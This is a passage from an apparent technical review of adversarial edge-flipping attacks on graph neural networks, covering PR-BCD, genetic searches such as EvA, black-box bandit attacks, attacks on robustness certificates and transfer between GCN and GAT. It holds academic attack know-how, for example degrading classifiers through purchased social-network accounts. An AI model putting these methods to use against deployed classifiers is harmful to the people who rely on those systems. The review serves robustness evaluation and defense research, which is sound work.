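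A larger graph may make a target easier to attack because it offers more possible false neighbours. The most damaging of 75,000 random candidates is likely to be worse for the target than the most damaging of Cora-ML's 2,809. An experimenter could test this on one large graph by fixing the trained model, the target and its real neighbourhood, and varying only the number of nodes that the attacker may link to the target.

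### PR-BCD in 2025 and 2026

PR-BCD has become a standard way to test defenses on graphs that are too large for older attacks. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) uses it on ogbn-arxiv with a budget of 10% of edges and reports that its defense keeps 58.6% accuracy.

The attack still has to compute gradients through the whole defended model, which can be the harder part. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) places a second network in front of the classifier to clean the graph. This network can clean ogbn-arxiv in batches on a 24 GB GPU. An adaptive attack with PR-BCD runs out of memory, however, because it has to store the network's vectors for all edges and for the sampled block at once. The defense has therefore been tested only against transfer attacks at this scale. The paper suggests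 that the attack's memory use could count as an advantage of the defense, but an attacker with more memory would not face the same limit.

*RGDM* (2026) tests its defense on Reddit and ogbn-arxiv with an improved version of DICE instead of PR-BCD, on the grounds that Nettack and projected gradient descent don't scale. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments on ogbn-arxiv, ordinary DICE lowered a GCN's accuracy by 3.5 points, while PR-BCD lowered it by 47 points with the same budget. A defense that withstands a DICE-based attack may therefore still fail against a gradient-based one.

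The usual budget of 10% of edges allows more than 116,000 flips on ogbn-arxiv. *EvA* (2025) argues that carrying over percentages from small graphs is unrealistic, and instead tests budgets of 0.1% to 1% and attackers who control only about 1,000 nodes. Its evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, does more damage than PR-BCD.

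## Attacks that search without gradients

An attacker who can only submit graphs and read the predictions cannot compute the model's gradients. An attacker with full access may also choose not to use gradients, because they can be a poor estimate of the effect of a whole flip. Both attackers can instead try complete sets of flips, run the model on each altered graph, and use the results to decide what to try next. Early searches of this kind in 2018 did not clearly outperform gradient attacks, and most later attacks used gradients again. In 2025, a better-designed search did more damage than PR-BCD, the gradient attack that works on random blocks of node pairs, but the search ran the model hundreds of thousands of times.

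### Learning which edge to delete

Dai and colleagues, who introduced GradArgmax, also designed two attacks that need only the model's output. The first, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. At each step, the program flips one edge, which it chooses based on the current graph and the target node. It receives a reward only after the last permitted flip, 1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if not. The program therefore needs only the predicted class, not the probabilities.

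The program learns a function $Q$ that estimates the final reward from each possible flip, and it picks the flip with the highest estimate. Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so Dai and colleagues split each flip into two choices:

$$Q_1(s,u)=\max_w Q_2(s,u,w).$$

Here $s$ is the current graph with its target, $Q_1$ scores the first end $u$ of the edge, and $Q_2$ scores the second end $w$ once $u$ is fixed. For the 2,708 papers of Cora, choosing the ends one at a time takes about 5,400 scores per flip, instead of 3.7 million for scoring every pair. Both functions are small graph neural networks trained on many targets, so the program can also propose flips for nodes it has never attacked.

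The second attack is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random sets of flips and favours those that raise the model's loss most. It combines pairs of them, keeping the edges that the two altered graphs share and a random selection of the edges found in only one, and sometimes moves one end of a flipped edge to another node. It repeats this process for ten rounds. The attacker needs the model's probabilities as well as the predicted class, because the loss is computed from them.

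For node classification, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete only one edge, within two hops of the target, and add none. They attacked a GCN on three citation graphs and on Finance, a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions whose 2.4 million nodes are buyers, sellers and credit cards. Because so few deletions were possible, they could also try all of them to find the strongest possible attack under this limit. The table gives the GCN's accuracy after the attacks.

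| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| GradArgmax | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| RL-S2V | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Best possible deletion | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

GradArgmax, the genetic algorithm and RL-S2V all come within 1.2 points of the best possible result, so the experiment can't show which of them searches best. The task was also too easy to need a clever search, because the genetic algorithm can evaluate up to 1,000 candidates per target, which is probably more than the number of edges around a typical paper. Even so, on Citeseer it missed a successful deletion for about 12 of the 1,000 targets.

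After training on one set of papers, RL-S2V chose edge deletions for 500 others without any access to the classifier. On Cora, these deletions lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletions and 70.8% for the best possible ones. This was a little over half of the possible reduction in accuracy. On Citeseer and PubMed, RL-S2V achieved about two-thirds of it.

With two changes per target, accuracy would have fallen to 60% or lower. Dai and colleagues allowed only one because papers in these graphs have few links, and deleting several might change a paper's correct topic. They also ruled out additions, which did far more damage than a deletion in the worked example for Nettack.

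### How two flips can reverse each other's effect

An attacker with a budget of one flip can test every candidate. When the budget is larger, flips interact, and two flips together can have the opposite effect from the one each has alone.

In an example using Nettack's linear surrogate, the target $v$ has one neighbour, $a$, which also links to a node $w$. A fourth node, $x$, has no links. The words of $v$, $a$ and $x$ favour the true class, with $r=-1$, and the words of $w$ favour another class, with $r=+4$. The attacker considers linking $v$ to $x$ and linking $x$ to $w$.

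| Flips | Weight of $v$ | Weight of $a$ | Weight of $x$ | Weight of $w$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.09 |
| Link $v$–$x$ | 0.389 | 0.222 | 0.340 | 0.136 | −0.41 |
| Link $x$–$w$ | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0 | 0.136 | −0.21 |
| Both | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | +0.11 |

The surrogate misclassifies $v$ when the loss is above zero. The first link gives $v$ another neighbour that supports the true class. The second raises the degree of $w$, which reduces $w$'s weight. Each link alone lowers the loss, but together they open a second two-step path from $w$ to $v$, and the surrogate misclassifies $v$. A greedy search would reject both links in the first round and never test the pair. In this small graph, linking $v$ directly to $w$ would raise the loss even further, to +0.67, but other graphs may not have a single flip that works.

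Such reversals also occur in real data. *EvA* tests individual nodes in Cora-ML by drawing random pairs of flips that share the node and running a two-layer GCN on the resulting graphs. It reports several reversals for each node, as well as single flips for which the gradient had the wrong sign. The experiment was a search for such cases and the paper gives no rate, so the results don't show how often they weaken a gradient attack.

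### EvA: evolving lists of edges

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi, Cao and Bojchevski released *EvA* in 2025 and published it at ICLR in 2026. Their attack, also called EvA, is a genetic algorithm like the one from 2018, but they redesigned almost every part. It is mainly a global attack, meant to lower accuracy across many test nodes.

EvA numbers all pairs of nodes and represents a candidate solution as a list of pairs to flip, with as many pairs as the budget allows. A candidate's fitness is the model's accuracy on the altered graph, and lower is better. In each generation, EvA selects good candidates, combines parts of them and makes a few random changes.

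Suppose a graph has six papers, numbered 0 to 5, and the attacker wants the model to misclassify papers 0 to 3. The model classifies all four correctly at first. The 15 pairs of papers are numbered row by row through the upper half of the adjacency matrix, from 0 (papers 0 and 1) to 14 (papers 4 and 5). The budget is three flips, and the population has four candidates. The misclassifications in this example are invented.

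| Candidate | Pairs it flips | Papers misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3, 6, 11 | 0–4, 1–3, 2–5 | 0 | 75% |
| B: 8, 1, 13 | 1–5, 0–2, 3–5 | 1 and 3 | 50% |
| C: 5, 2, 9 | 1–2, 0–3, 2–3 | none | 100% |
| D: 4, 10, 12 | 0–5, 2–4, 3–4 | 2 | 75% |

EvA selects each parent by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and keeping the fitter one. Say A beats C and B beats D. Crossover then cuts both winners at a random place, here after the first number, and joins the start of A to the end of B. The child is 3, 1, 13, which flips 0–4, 0–2 and 3–5. Suppose the model now misclassifies papers 0 and 3, so the child is as fit as B.

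Mutation replaces random entries, in this case pair 1 (papers 0 and 2). Plain random mutation might choose 4–5, which involves no target. EvA's adaptive targeted mutation requires at least one end of the new pair to be a target that the model still classifies correctly, here paper 1 or 2. Suppose it picks pair 7, a link between papers 1 and 4, and the model then misclassifies paper 1 too. The child 3, 7, 13 reduces accuracy to 25%, lower than with any candidate in the old population. The best old candidates and the new children form the next generation.

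In most experiments, the population has 1,024 candidates and evolves for 500 generations. Each crossover uses 30 cuts, and each entry has a 1% chance of mutating. A list may contain the same pair twice, which wastes a flip but never puts the list over the budget.

These lists also save memory. On Cora-ML, storing a yes or no for every pair of nodes would take 3.9 million entries per candidate, or 4 billion for the whole population. With a budget of 150 flips, the lists take about 154,000 numbers for the whole population. EvA also combines many altered copies of the graph into one large graph, with no edges between the copies, so the model can evaluate the whole population in a single pass if there is enough memory.

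### How much stronger is it?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues use an inductive setup, which withholds the test papers from the model until after training. On Cora-ML, they attack a GCN that classifies 81.1% of its 281 test papers correctly. They define the budget as a share of the edges attached to the test papers. These number roughly 1,500, so a 1% budget allows about 15 flips, while 1% of all edges in the graph would allow 79.

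At a 1% budget, EvA lowers accuracy to 74.8% and PR-BCD lowers it to 76.4%. The gap is widest at a 10% budget, at 16.5 percentage points. The table also shows the separate effect of each of EvA's two main improvements.

| Attack on Cora-ML | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 52.7% |
| Genetic search with cross-entropy and random mutation | 80.3% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 75.1% |
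| The same with adaptive targeted mutation | 76.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| The same with accuracy as fitness | 69.4% | 54.0% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| EvA (both improvements) | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

The choice of fitness function matters most. At a 10% budget, using accuracy instead of cross-entropy as the fitness function lowers the model's remaining accuracy by 28.5 points, while the better mutation alone lowers it by 8.1 points. Cross-entropy wastes flips on papers that the model already misclassifies, as it does in gradient attacks.

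A separate comparison in *EvA* gives the 2018 genetic algorithm the same figures as the row with adaptive targeted mutation. Those figures seem to come from a version of the older attack that uses EvA's own mutation rule. If so, the original design is even weaker than they indicate.

Using accuracy as the fitness measure explains only part of EvA's lead over PR-BCD. With the tanh margin that PR-BCD uses, EvA did only slightly worse than with accuracy. The researchers suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima. Its random blocks don't seem to be the problem, because ordinary projected gradient descent over all node pairs leaves 59.1% accuracy at a 10% budget, slightly more than PR-BCD does.

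The 5% result corresponds to about 75 flips, and the model misclassifies 79 more test papers than before, or about one per flip. The ratio can be this high because a link between two test papers on different topics can cause the model to misclassify both.

On average, EvA lowers accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. At a 10% budget, it leaves a GCN with 58.3% accuracy on Citeseer and 42.9% on PubMed, while PR-BCD leaves 74.3% and 55.5%. At a 15% budget, EvA leaves a GAT with 9.4% accuracy on Cora-ML, compared with 39.9% for PR-BCD.

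Other results in *EvA* are much closer. On Amazon-Computers, a denser graph that links products bought together, EvA's lead over PR-BCD shrinks from 4.3 points at a 1% budget to 1.9 points at 10%. The 10% budget allows thousands of flips, which may be too many for a population of this size to optimize well. In the transductive setup, EvA and two gradient attacks on a GCN were within about two points of each other at budgets of 15% and 20%. The 11-point average therefore depends partly on the setup.

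EvA is also much weaker when no node's degree may grow by more than half. To respect this limit, it ranks flips by how many candidates in the population contain them, then accepts them in that order as long as both endpoints stay within the limit. At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, this attack lowers the GCN's accuracy to 56.1%, compared with 42.0% without the limit. A version of PR-BCD with the same limit lowers it to 64.4%.

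### Large graphs: one group of targets at a time

The ogbn-arxiv graph has 14 billion node pairs, so even a good search covers only a tiny part of the possible attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore split the test papers into 98 groups of about 500. EvA attacks the first group with its share of the budget, starts from the resulting graph to attack the second, and continues until it has attacked them all.

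Four flips in Cora-ML give about $2.4\times10^{26}$ possible lists, but splitting the attack into two parts of two flips each reduces this to $3.1\times10^{13}$. The drawback is that the attack on one group can't take later groups into account. Splitting brought no benefit on Cora-ML, but it accounted for most of the improvement on ogbn-arxiv, where a GCN has 70.5% accuracy without an attack.

| Attack on ogbn-arxiv | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
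|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic algorithm with sparse lists | 69.8% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| EvA on all targets together | 66.9% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| EvA on one group at a time | 61.1% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 47.6% |

The 2018 algorithm runs out of memory without sparse lists. EvA has no clear advantage over PR-BCD without splitting. It is stronger by about 0.6 points at a 0.1% budget and 1.1 points at 0.5%, but PR-BCD is stronger at 1%, where it leaves 66.3% accuracy. Splitting also makes PR-BCD much stronger, although EvA stays ahead when both use it. Enlarging PR-BCD's block to 10 million pairs, the most that fit in memory, helped less than splitting did.

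In another test, the attacker controls 1,000 random nodes and targets 1,500 others, as could happen if someone bought 1,000 accounts in a social network. With a 1% budget, EvA lowers accuracy to 59.3% and PR-BCD lowers it to 64.9%. With a 5% budget, the results are close, at 53.9% and 54.7%.

### Why accuracy fails for a single target

Accuracy works as a fitness measure when there are hundreds of targets, because a slightly better candidate usually causes one more misclassification. With a single target, accuracy is either 1 or 0, so all unsuccessful candidates have the same fitness, whether they almost change the prediction or make it harder to change. Selection among them is then random. EvA therefore uses the tanh margin in local attacks, because it can change even when the predicted class doesn't. Computing the margin requires the model's output scores, whereas the global attack can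 work with predicted classes alone.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked nodes in Cora-ML one at a time, raising the budget from one flip up to ten until the prediction changed. After ten flips, EvA had failed on two nodes and PR-BCD on 16, although PR-BCD was better with only one flip.

With a budget of one flip, each list contains a single pair, so crossover has nothing to combine. At the usual mutation rate, only about ten of the 1,024 candidates would change in each generation, so EvA would mostly evaluate the same flips again. An attacker could instead test all 2,809 possible links of the target with far less effort and be certain of finding the best. With two or more flips, EvA was the stronger attack. This may be because it benefits from interactions between flips, but it could also be because EvA ran the model many more times.

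### Attacking certificates and prediction sets

Because EvA needs no gradient, it can optimize any quantity the attacker can compute from the model's output. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use this flexibility to attack two kinds of guarantee.

The first is a certificate based on randomized smoothing. A smoothed model classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a majority vote. If a large enough share of the votes agree, a proof guarantees that no change within a certain budget can alter the result. EvA searches for flips that leave as few nodes as possible with enough votes. Fewer predictions on the altered graph are then certified, though each proof still holds for the graph it was computed on. On Cora-ML, an attack budget of 5% pushed the share of nodes with correct and certified predictions below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The smoothed model's ordinary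 accuracy did not change, so checking accuracy on labelled papers would not reveal the attack.

The second is conformal prediction, which predicts a set of classes instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee assumes that the test nodes resemble the nodes used to calibrate the sets. EvA either breaks this resemblance, so that the sets miss the true class more often than the guarantee allows, or makes the sets too large to be useful. It succeeded at both on Cora-ML, although the share of sets containing the true class fell more slowly for a model trained on attacked graphs.

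### The cost of querying the model

With its usual settings, EvA evaluates 1,024 candidates in each of 500 generations, or 512,000 altered graphs for one attack on Cora-ML. PR-BCD computes 600 gradients in the same comparison. On ogbn-arxiv, EvA evaluates 45 candidates in each of 300 generations for each of the 98 groups, or about 1.3 million evaluations in total.

This search is practical for someone who has the model on their own computer. On PubMed, EvA and PR-BCD did similar damage in under a minute. EvA continued to improve with more time or a larger population, while PR-BCD hardly improved with more time. So EvA is useful to developers for testing their own models.

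Joining many candidates into one large graph saves computing time, but an outside attacker would still need a remote model to accept every altered graph and return predictions for it. If the attacker can test a link only by creating it in a real social network, half a million trials are infeasible. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this many model runs can be unrealistic and leave a more efficient version to future work. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), which concerns labels for whole graphs, adds that frequent queries make an attacker easier to detect.

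Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, designed an attack on single nodes for this situation and allowed it 50 queries. An obvious way to replace gradients is to change each possible edge slightly, one at a time, and record the effect. For a target in Cora, this would take 2,709 queries for a single gradient. Wang and colleagues estimate the gradient from one query instead:

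$$\hat g=\frac{N}{\delta}\,L(s)\,u .$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $u$ is a random direction of length 1. The attack keeps a list of fractional flips, moves it a small distance $\delta$ in the direction $u$, and turns the largest entries into whole flips $s$. It then queries the model to get the loss $L(s)$ and uses the gradient estimate to take a projected gradient step. A single estimate is very noisy, but averaging many gives roughly the right direction. The attack needs the model's confidence scores, not just its labels.

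Wang and colleagues also prove that, over $T$ queries, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed set of flips by at most a constant times $\sqrt N\,T^{3/4}$. The bound on the average excess per query therefore shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt N/T^{1/4}$. If the constant were 1, this bound would take about 460,000 queries on Cora to fall below 2, the largest possible difference between two margins computed from probabilities. At 50 queries, the guarantee is too weak to be useful, and the evidence for the attack comes from its experiments.

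An attacker can also avoid querying the victim model. *Blackknife* (2026) attacks networks with several types of nodes and links. It trains a surrogate on the direct neighbourhoods and known labels of a batch of targets, then rewires edges while keeping each target's number of links of each type the same. The attacker must still be able to observe enough labelled targets to train the surrogate.

### Ranking edges by their place in the graph

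*SEA* (Wang, 2025) proposes an attack that needs neither gradients nor repeated queries. The first version, from November 2025, deletes or adds whole edges, so it counts as an edge-flipping attack here. But it requires access to the model's internals, because it compares the citation graph with a second graph that links each paper to the 20 papers with the most similar hidden vectors.

The comparison assigns each node a number $z_p$ so that the following ratio is as large as possible, leaving aside a correction for degree:

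$$\frac{\sum_{\text{citations }p,q}(z_p-z_q)^2}{\sum_{\text{hidden neighbours }p,q}(z_p-z_q)^2}.$$

A large ratio means the numbers assigned to papers differ strongly between papers that cite each other but hardly at all between papers the model treats as similar. An eigenvalue calculation finds the 16 best such assignments, which together give each paper a position in a 16-dimensional space. Wang treats edges between nearby papers as supporting correct predictions and deletes those first. The addition attack links each correctly classified test paper to the most distant paper of another class that it finds.

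Wang tested both attacks on a GCN with fixed weights on Citeseer. Deleting 5% of the edges left accuracy at 66.9%, compared with 67.9% for random deletions. Deleting 30% left it at 65.5%, compared with 67.1%. Adding 227 edges left accuracy at 67.7%, and adding 682, the most the method could propose, left it at 66.7%.

These effects are small, and probably smaller than they first appear. Wang measures them from a clean accuracy of 70.0%, the best value reached during training. The addition attack found only 682 correctly classified test papers, and the standard Citeseer split has 1,000, so the attacked model's accuracy was probably 68.2%. If so, adding 227 edges lowered accuracy by only half a point, and deleting 30% of all edges lowered it by 2.7 points. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Citeseer, projected gradient descent raised misclassification by up to 8.2 points with a budget of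 5% of edges. SEA scores each edge by where it lies in the graph, but never runs the model on an altered graph to see whether flipping that edge changes a prediction.

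## Transfer between GCN, GAT and other architectures

An attacker who can neither query the victim model freely nor compute its gradients can use a transfer attack, which computes edge flips on a surrogate model and applies them to the victim. Nettack, for example, transfers flips from its surrogate to DeepWalk and Column Network. Researchers also use transfer attacks to test new models. A model that withstands the attack may be robust, or it may differ so much from the surrogate that the flips don't work on it. The evidence on which explanation is correct is most disputed for the graph attention network (GAT).

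### Why flips carry over, and why they may not

Nearly all the architectures in these experiments combine a node's features with those of its neighbours, so in a homophilous graph a link to a node of another class misleads any of them. Some architectures are closer relatives still. APPNP spreads its initial class scores $H^{(0)}$ along the edges by repeating the step

$$H^{(k+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat A H^{(k)}+\alpha H^{(0)},$$

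where $\alpha$ is the random walk's chance of jumping back. As Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, point out, setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves the averaging step of a GCN. A flip therefore enters both models through the same matrix $\hat A$. The effect can still differ, because APPNP usually takes about ten such steps and mixes in the node's own scores each time. A flip chosen for its effect within two hops then competes with evidence from further away.

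GAT does not use $\hat A$ at all. It gives each neighbour $u$ of a node $v$ a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$e_{vu}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^{\top}Wh_v+a_2^{\top}Wh_u\big),\qquad w_{vu}=\frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_k\exp(e_{vk})}.$$

The vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the matrix $W$ come from training. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours.

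This example reuses the target from the Nettack example and its two neighbours, which have no other links. All three nodes have $r=-1$, which favours the true class, and the attacker adds a link to a node $x$ with $r=+4$. For simplicity, the table uses a single averaging step. A positive weighted sum means the model misclassifies the target. In the GAT rows, the target and its two real neighbours each have a score of 1.

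| Model and false neighbour | Weight of $x$ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, $x$ has no other links | 0.354 | +0.46 |
| GCN, $x$ has six other links | 0.177 | −0.25 |
| GAT, $x$ has a score of 1 | 0.250 | +0.25 |
| GAT, $x$ has a score of −1 | 0.043 | −0.78 |
| GAT, $x$ has a score of 3 | 0.711 | +2.56 |

For the GCN, only the degrees matter, as before. For GAT, the degree of $x$ makes no difference, and the same edge can have almost no effect or outweigh all the real neighbours, depending only on the features. An attacker who computes flips on a GCN cannot tell these cases apart.

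An attacker can also exploit GAT's formula because the neighbour's part of the score, $a_2^{\top}Wh_u$, does not depend on the target. A node that ranks high for one target therefore ranks high for every target, at least within one set of attention weights (GAT usually trains several in parallel). An attacker who can find such nodes in another class needs very few flips.

### Eight architectures as source and target

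*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It tests GCN, SGC, GAT, APPNP, GraphSAGE, ChebNet, GIN and AirGNN. ChebNet is a forerunner of the GCN that reaches several hops in one layer, GIN adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, and AirGNN is a variant of APPNP that adjusts how much of its own features each node keeps.

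For the transfer test, they used Mettack, the family of attacks that includes Meta-Self and computes gradients through the training process. It could change 5% of the edges. They measured transfer by comparing the target model's accuracy under borrowed flips with its accuracy under flips computed for that model:

$$\mathrm{ATR}=\frac{\text{accuracy under transferred attack}-\text{accuracy under own attack}}{\text{accuracy under own attack}}.$$

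If a model keeps 60% accuracy under an attack built against it and 72% under a transferred one, the rate is 0.2. A rate of zero means the transferred flips are equally harmful, and a negative rate means they are more harmful.

GAT was the best source of flips, judging by its rates, which were the lowest. Flips from the other models generally transferred weakly. GCN was an easy target. GAT and APPNP were the hardest, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of strong robustness.

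The measure doesn't support that last inference. A high rate for GAT as a target means that flips computed on GAT itself do much more damage than flips transferred from other models. This is expected of a model that other surrogates represent poorly, whether or not it is robust.

The rate also ignores accuracy on the unaltered graph. In the main results on Cora, a GCN has 73.5% accuracy without an attack and 69.7% under Mettack, while a GAT has 75.5% and 70.0%. If the accuracy under Mettack is the baseline, flips that did no harm would still score only 0.055 on the GCN and 0.078 on the GAT. Some of the difference between the two targets could therefore come from the formula alone.

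In a second comparison, between GCNs of different depths, flips computed on a two-layer GCN did more damage to a four-layer GCN than flips computed on the four-layer model itself. The search on the four-layer model must therefore have missed better flips, so a model's own attack is not a consistently strong baseline.

#### Two changes per target with Nettack

The same study tested Nettack with two structural changes per target. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

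| Graph | GCN | SGC | GAT | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65.6% | 68.1% | 81.6% | 71.0% |
| Citeseer | 65.4% | 63.8% | 85.7% | 66.4% |
| PubMed | 28.3% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

GAT is ahead by 16 points on Cora and almost 50 on PubMed. However, Wu and colleagues retrained every target model on the altered graph for all their attack results, including this table, so none of these figures describes an evasion attack on fixed weights. They leave evasion for future work.

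The PubMed row is doubtful for another reason. SGC has the same linear form as Nettack's surrogate, so it should be among the easiest models to attack, yet it keeps 74.6% accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a retrained SGC kept 2.0% on PubMed when the budget equalled the target's degree. GAT's 77.8% is almost the same as its 78.4% on the whole test set without an attack. Perhaps the figures for some models cover the whole test set and those for others cover only the attacked nodes. If so, the 50-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of attention. The Cora and Citeseer rows don't show this split, and they suggest that flips chosen using a linearized GCN work less well on GAT.

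### A universal attack that transfers almost fully

An earlier experiment found no such weakness. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) looked for a small set of "anchor" nodes that an attacker could use against any target. To attack a node, the attacker flips its connection to every anchor, which nearly always means adding a link. In the notation of projected gradient descent, the flip matrix $S$ has the same vector $p$ in the target's row and column for every target, and zeros elsewhere.

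Zang and colleagues computed $p$ on a GCN with fixed weights:

1. Start with no anchors and go through the training nodes in turn.
2. If flipping the current anchors does not change a node's prediction, find the smallest fractional change to $p$ that moves the node across the nearest decision boundary. Add this change to $p$.
3. Project $p$ onto a sphere of fixed radius, which limits the number of anchors, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
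4. After each pass through the training nodes, round every entry at 0.5. Stop when the anchors change the predictions for at least 90% of these nodes.

The attack used an average of 7.9 anchors on Cora, 7.7 on Citeseer and 26.6 on PolBlogs. The next table gives its success rate on the GCN and on three models that the search did not use. One of them, node2vec, is a variant of DeepWalk with a different kind of random walk.

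| Graph | GCN (source) | GAT | DeepWalk | node2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.2% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| Citeseer | 77.1% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 74.1% |
| PolBlogs | 43.1% | 38.9% | 33.2% | 41.6% |

On the two citation graphs, GAT is as easy to attack as the GCN on which the anchors were found.

This happened because nearly all the anchors in a set belonged to one class, and 99.9% of the successful attacks on Cora moved the target into that class. The attack succeeded on 96.5% of the nodes that the model had assigned to other classes, and on none that it had already assigned to the anchors' class. A paper in Cora has about four links on average, so eight false neighbours from a single class outweigh the real ones in the model's prediction.

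Little of this depends on the GCN's gradients. Zang and colleagues also tested anchors chosen only because the GCN assigned them most confidently to one class. This attack succeeded on 79.6% of the targets on Cora, compared with 22.0% for random anchors. When most of a node's neighbours come from the anchor class, they mislead a model with learned weights as well as one with fixed weights, unless the learned weights suppress that whole class.

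Zang and colleagues use the same anchors for every target but flip the links for one target at a time, so the altered graph differs for each target. If an attacker linked the anchors to 1,000 targets at once, the degree normalization in a GCN would cut the weight of each false link from roughly 0.11 to below 0.01. GAT has no such normalization, so it would lack this protection.

The disagreement between the two studies is largely due to their budgets. In Wu and colleagues' transfer test, 5% of the edges on Cora is about one flip for every ten papers. An attack with so few flips has to target the nodes closest to the decision boundary, and those differ between models. Zang and colleagues allow eight flips per target, which can change even a confident prediction on almost any model. The more the budget exceeds the number of flips needed to change the victim model's prediction, the less the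 choice of surrogate matters. The attacks also have different aims. Every flip in the universal attack changes an edge at the target node, while a global attack also involves selecting which nodes to target.

### Is GAT robust, or only a poor match for the surrogate?

Separating the two explanations requires attacking the same trained GAT twice, once with flips computed on a GCN and once with an adaptive attack on the GAT itself. Hou and colleagues did this while testing their own defended model, RUNG. They used projected gradient descent with fixed model weights and a two-layer GCN as the surrogate. The table shows accuracy with a global budget of 10% of edges.

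| Graph | Victim | No attack | Flips from a GCN | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 85.0% | 70.6% | 69.6% |
| Cora-ML | APPNP | 86.3% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 83.5% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 74.8% | 62.1% | 60.9% |
| Citeseer | APPNP | 75.3% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 73.4% | 64.6% | 60.4% |

Flips chosen on the GCN surrogate cause more than 90% as much damage as an adaptive attack when the victim is another GCN. They cause 82% to 85% as much when the victim is APPNP, which uses the same matrix $\hat A$ as GCN, and 68% as much on both graphs when the victim is GAT.

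On Citeseer, that loss accounts for GAT's whole advantage over the GCN, which is 2.5 points under transferred flips. Under adaptive attacks, GAT is half a point behind. On Cora-ML, GAT's lead shrinks from 4.5 points under transferred flips to 1.6 under adaptive attacks. With a budget of 40% of edges, it is still 8.3 points ahead.

Results differ for attacks on single nodes. All figures in this table come from adaptive attacks, with budgets set as a share of the target's degree.

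| Graph | Victim | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 80.7% | 30.7% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 79.3% | 44.7% | 27.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 74.7% | 15.3% | 13.3% | 12.0% | 9.3% |

At the smallest budget, GAT is the weaker model, by 10 points on Cora-ML and 29 on Citeseer. This matches the numerical example if the attacker can find false neighbours that attract most of the attention. Results vary widely between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points for GAT, so the difference on Cora-ML could be chance, though the one on Citeseer is less likely to be.

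At larger budgets, the order reverses, but this seems to be because the attack on GAT is weak. On Citeseer, GAT's accuracy rises from 12.0% at a budget of 100% to 12.7% at 150%. Under the best attack, accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can always repeat the smaller attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues prevent such rises by including every successful attack at a lower budget among the attempts at higher ones. Fractional edges are also a problem for attacks on GAT, because its softmax runs over a list of neighbours and the original formula doesn't define how to include part of a neighbour. The attacker must choose a rule for this, and a poor rule gives poor gradients.

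EvA needs no gradients, so it avoids this problem. In the earlier results on Cora-ML, both EvA and PR-BCD left GAT with much lower accuracy than a GCN at a 15% budget. Those tests were inductive, while Hou and colleagues use the transductive setting, which may explain why GAT keeps a lead on Cora-ML in their study but not in the earlier results. Neither study supports the idea that learned attention weights protect a model from an attacker who can see them. GAT resists Nettack and other transferred attacks mostly because it differs from the surrogate model they were built on.

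The same gap appears in other architectures. Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred attacks between an ordinary GCN and seven defended models, though GAT was not among them. The adaptive attack designed for the victim was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases. Robustness, measured by combining accuracy over many attack budgets, was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under flips from a GCN. For most of the models, however, flips from at least one other model also transferred well. That model was often ProGNN, which learns a cleaned version of the graph during training. An attacker without access to the victim could therefore benefit from trying flips from several surrogates.

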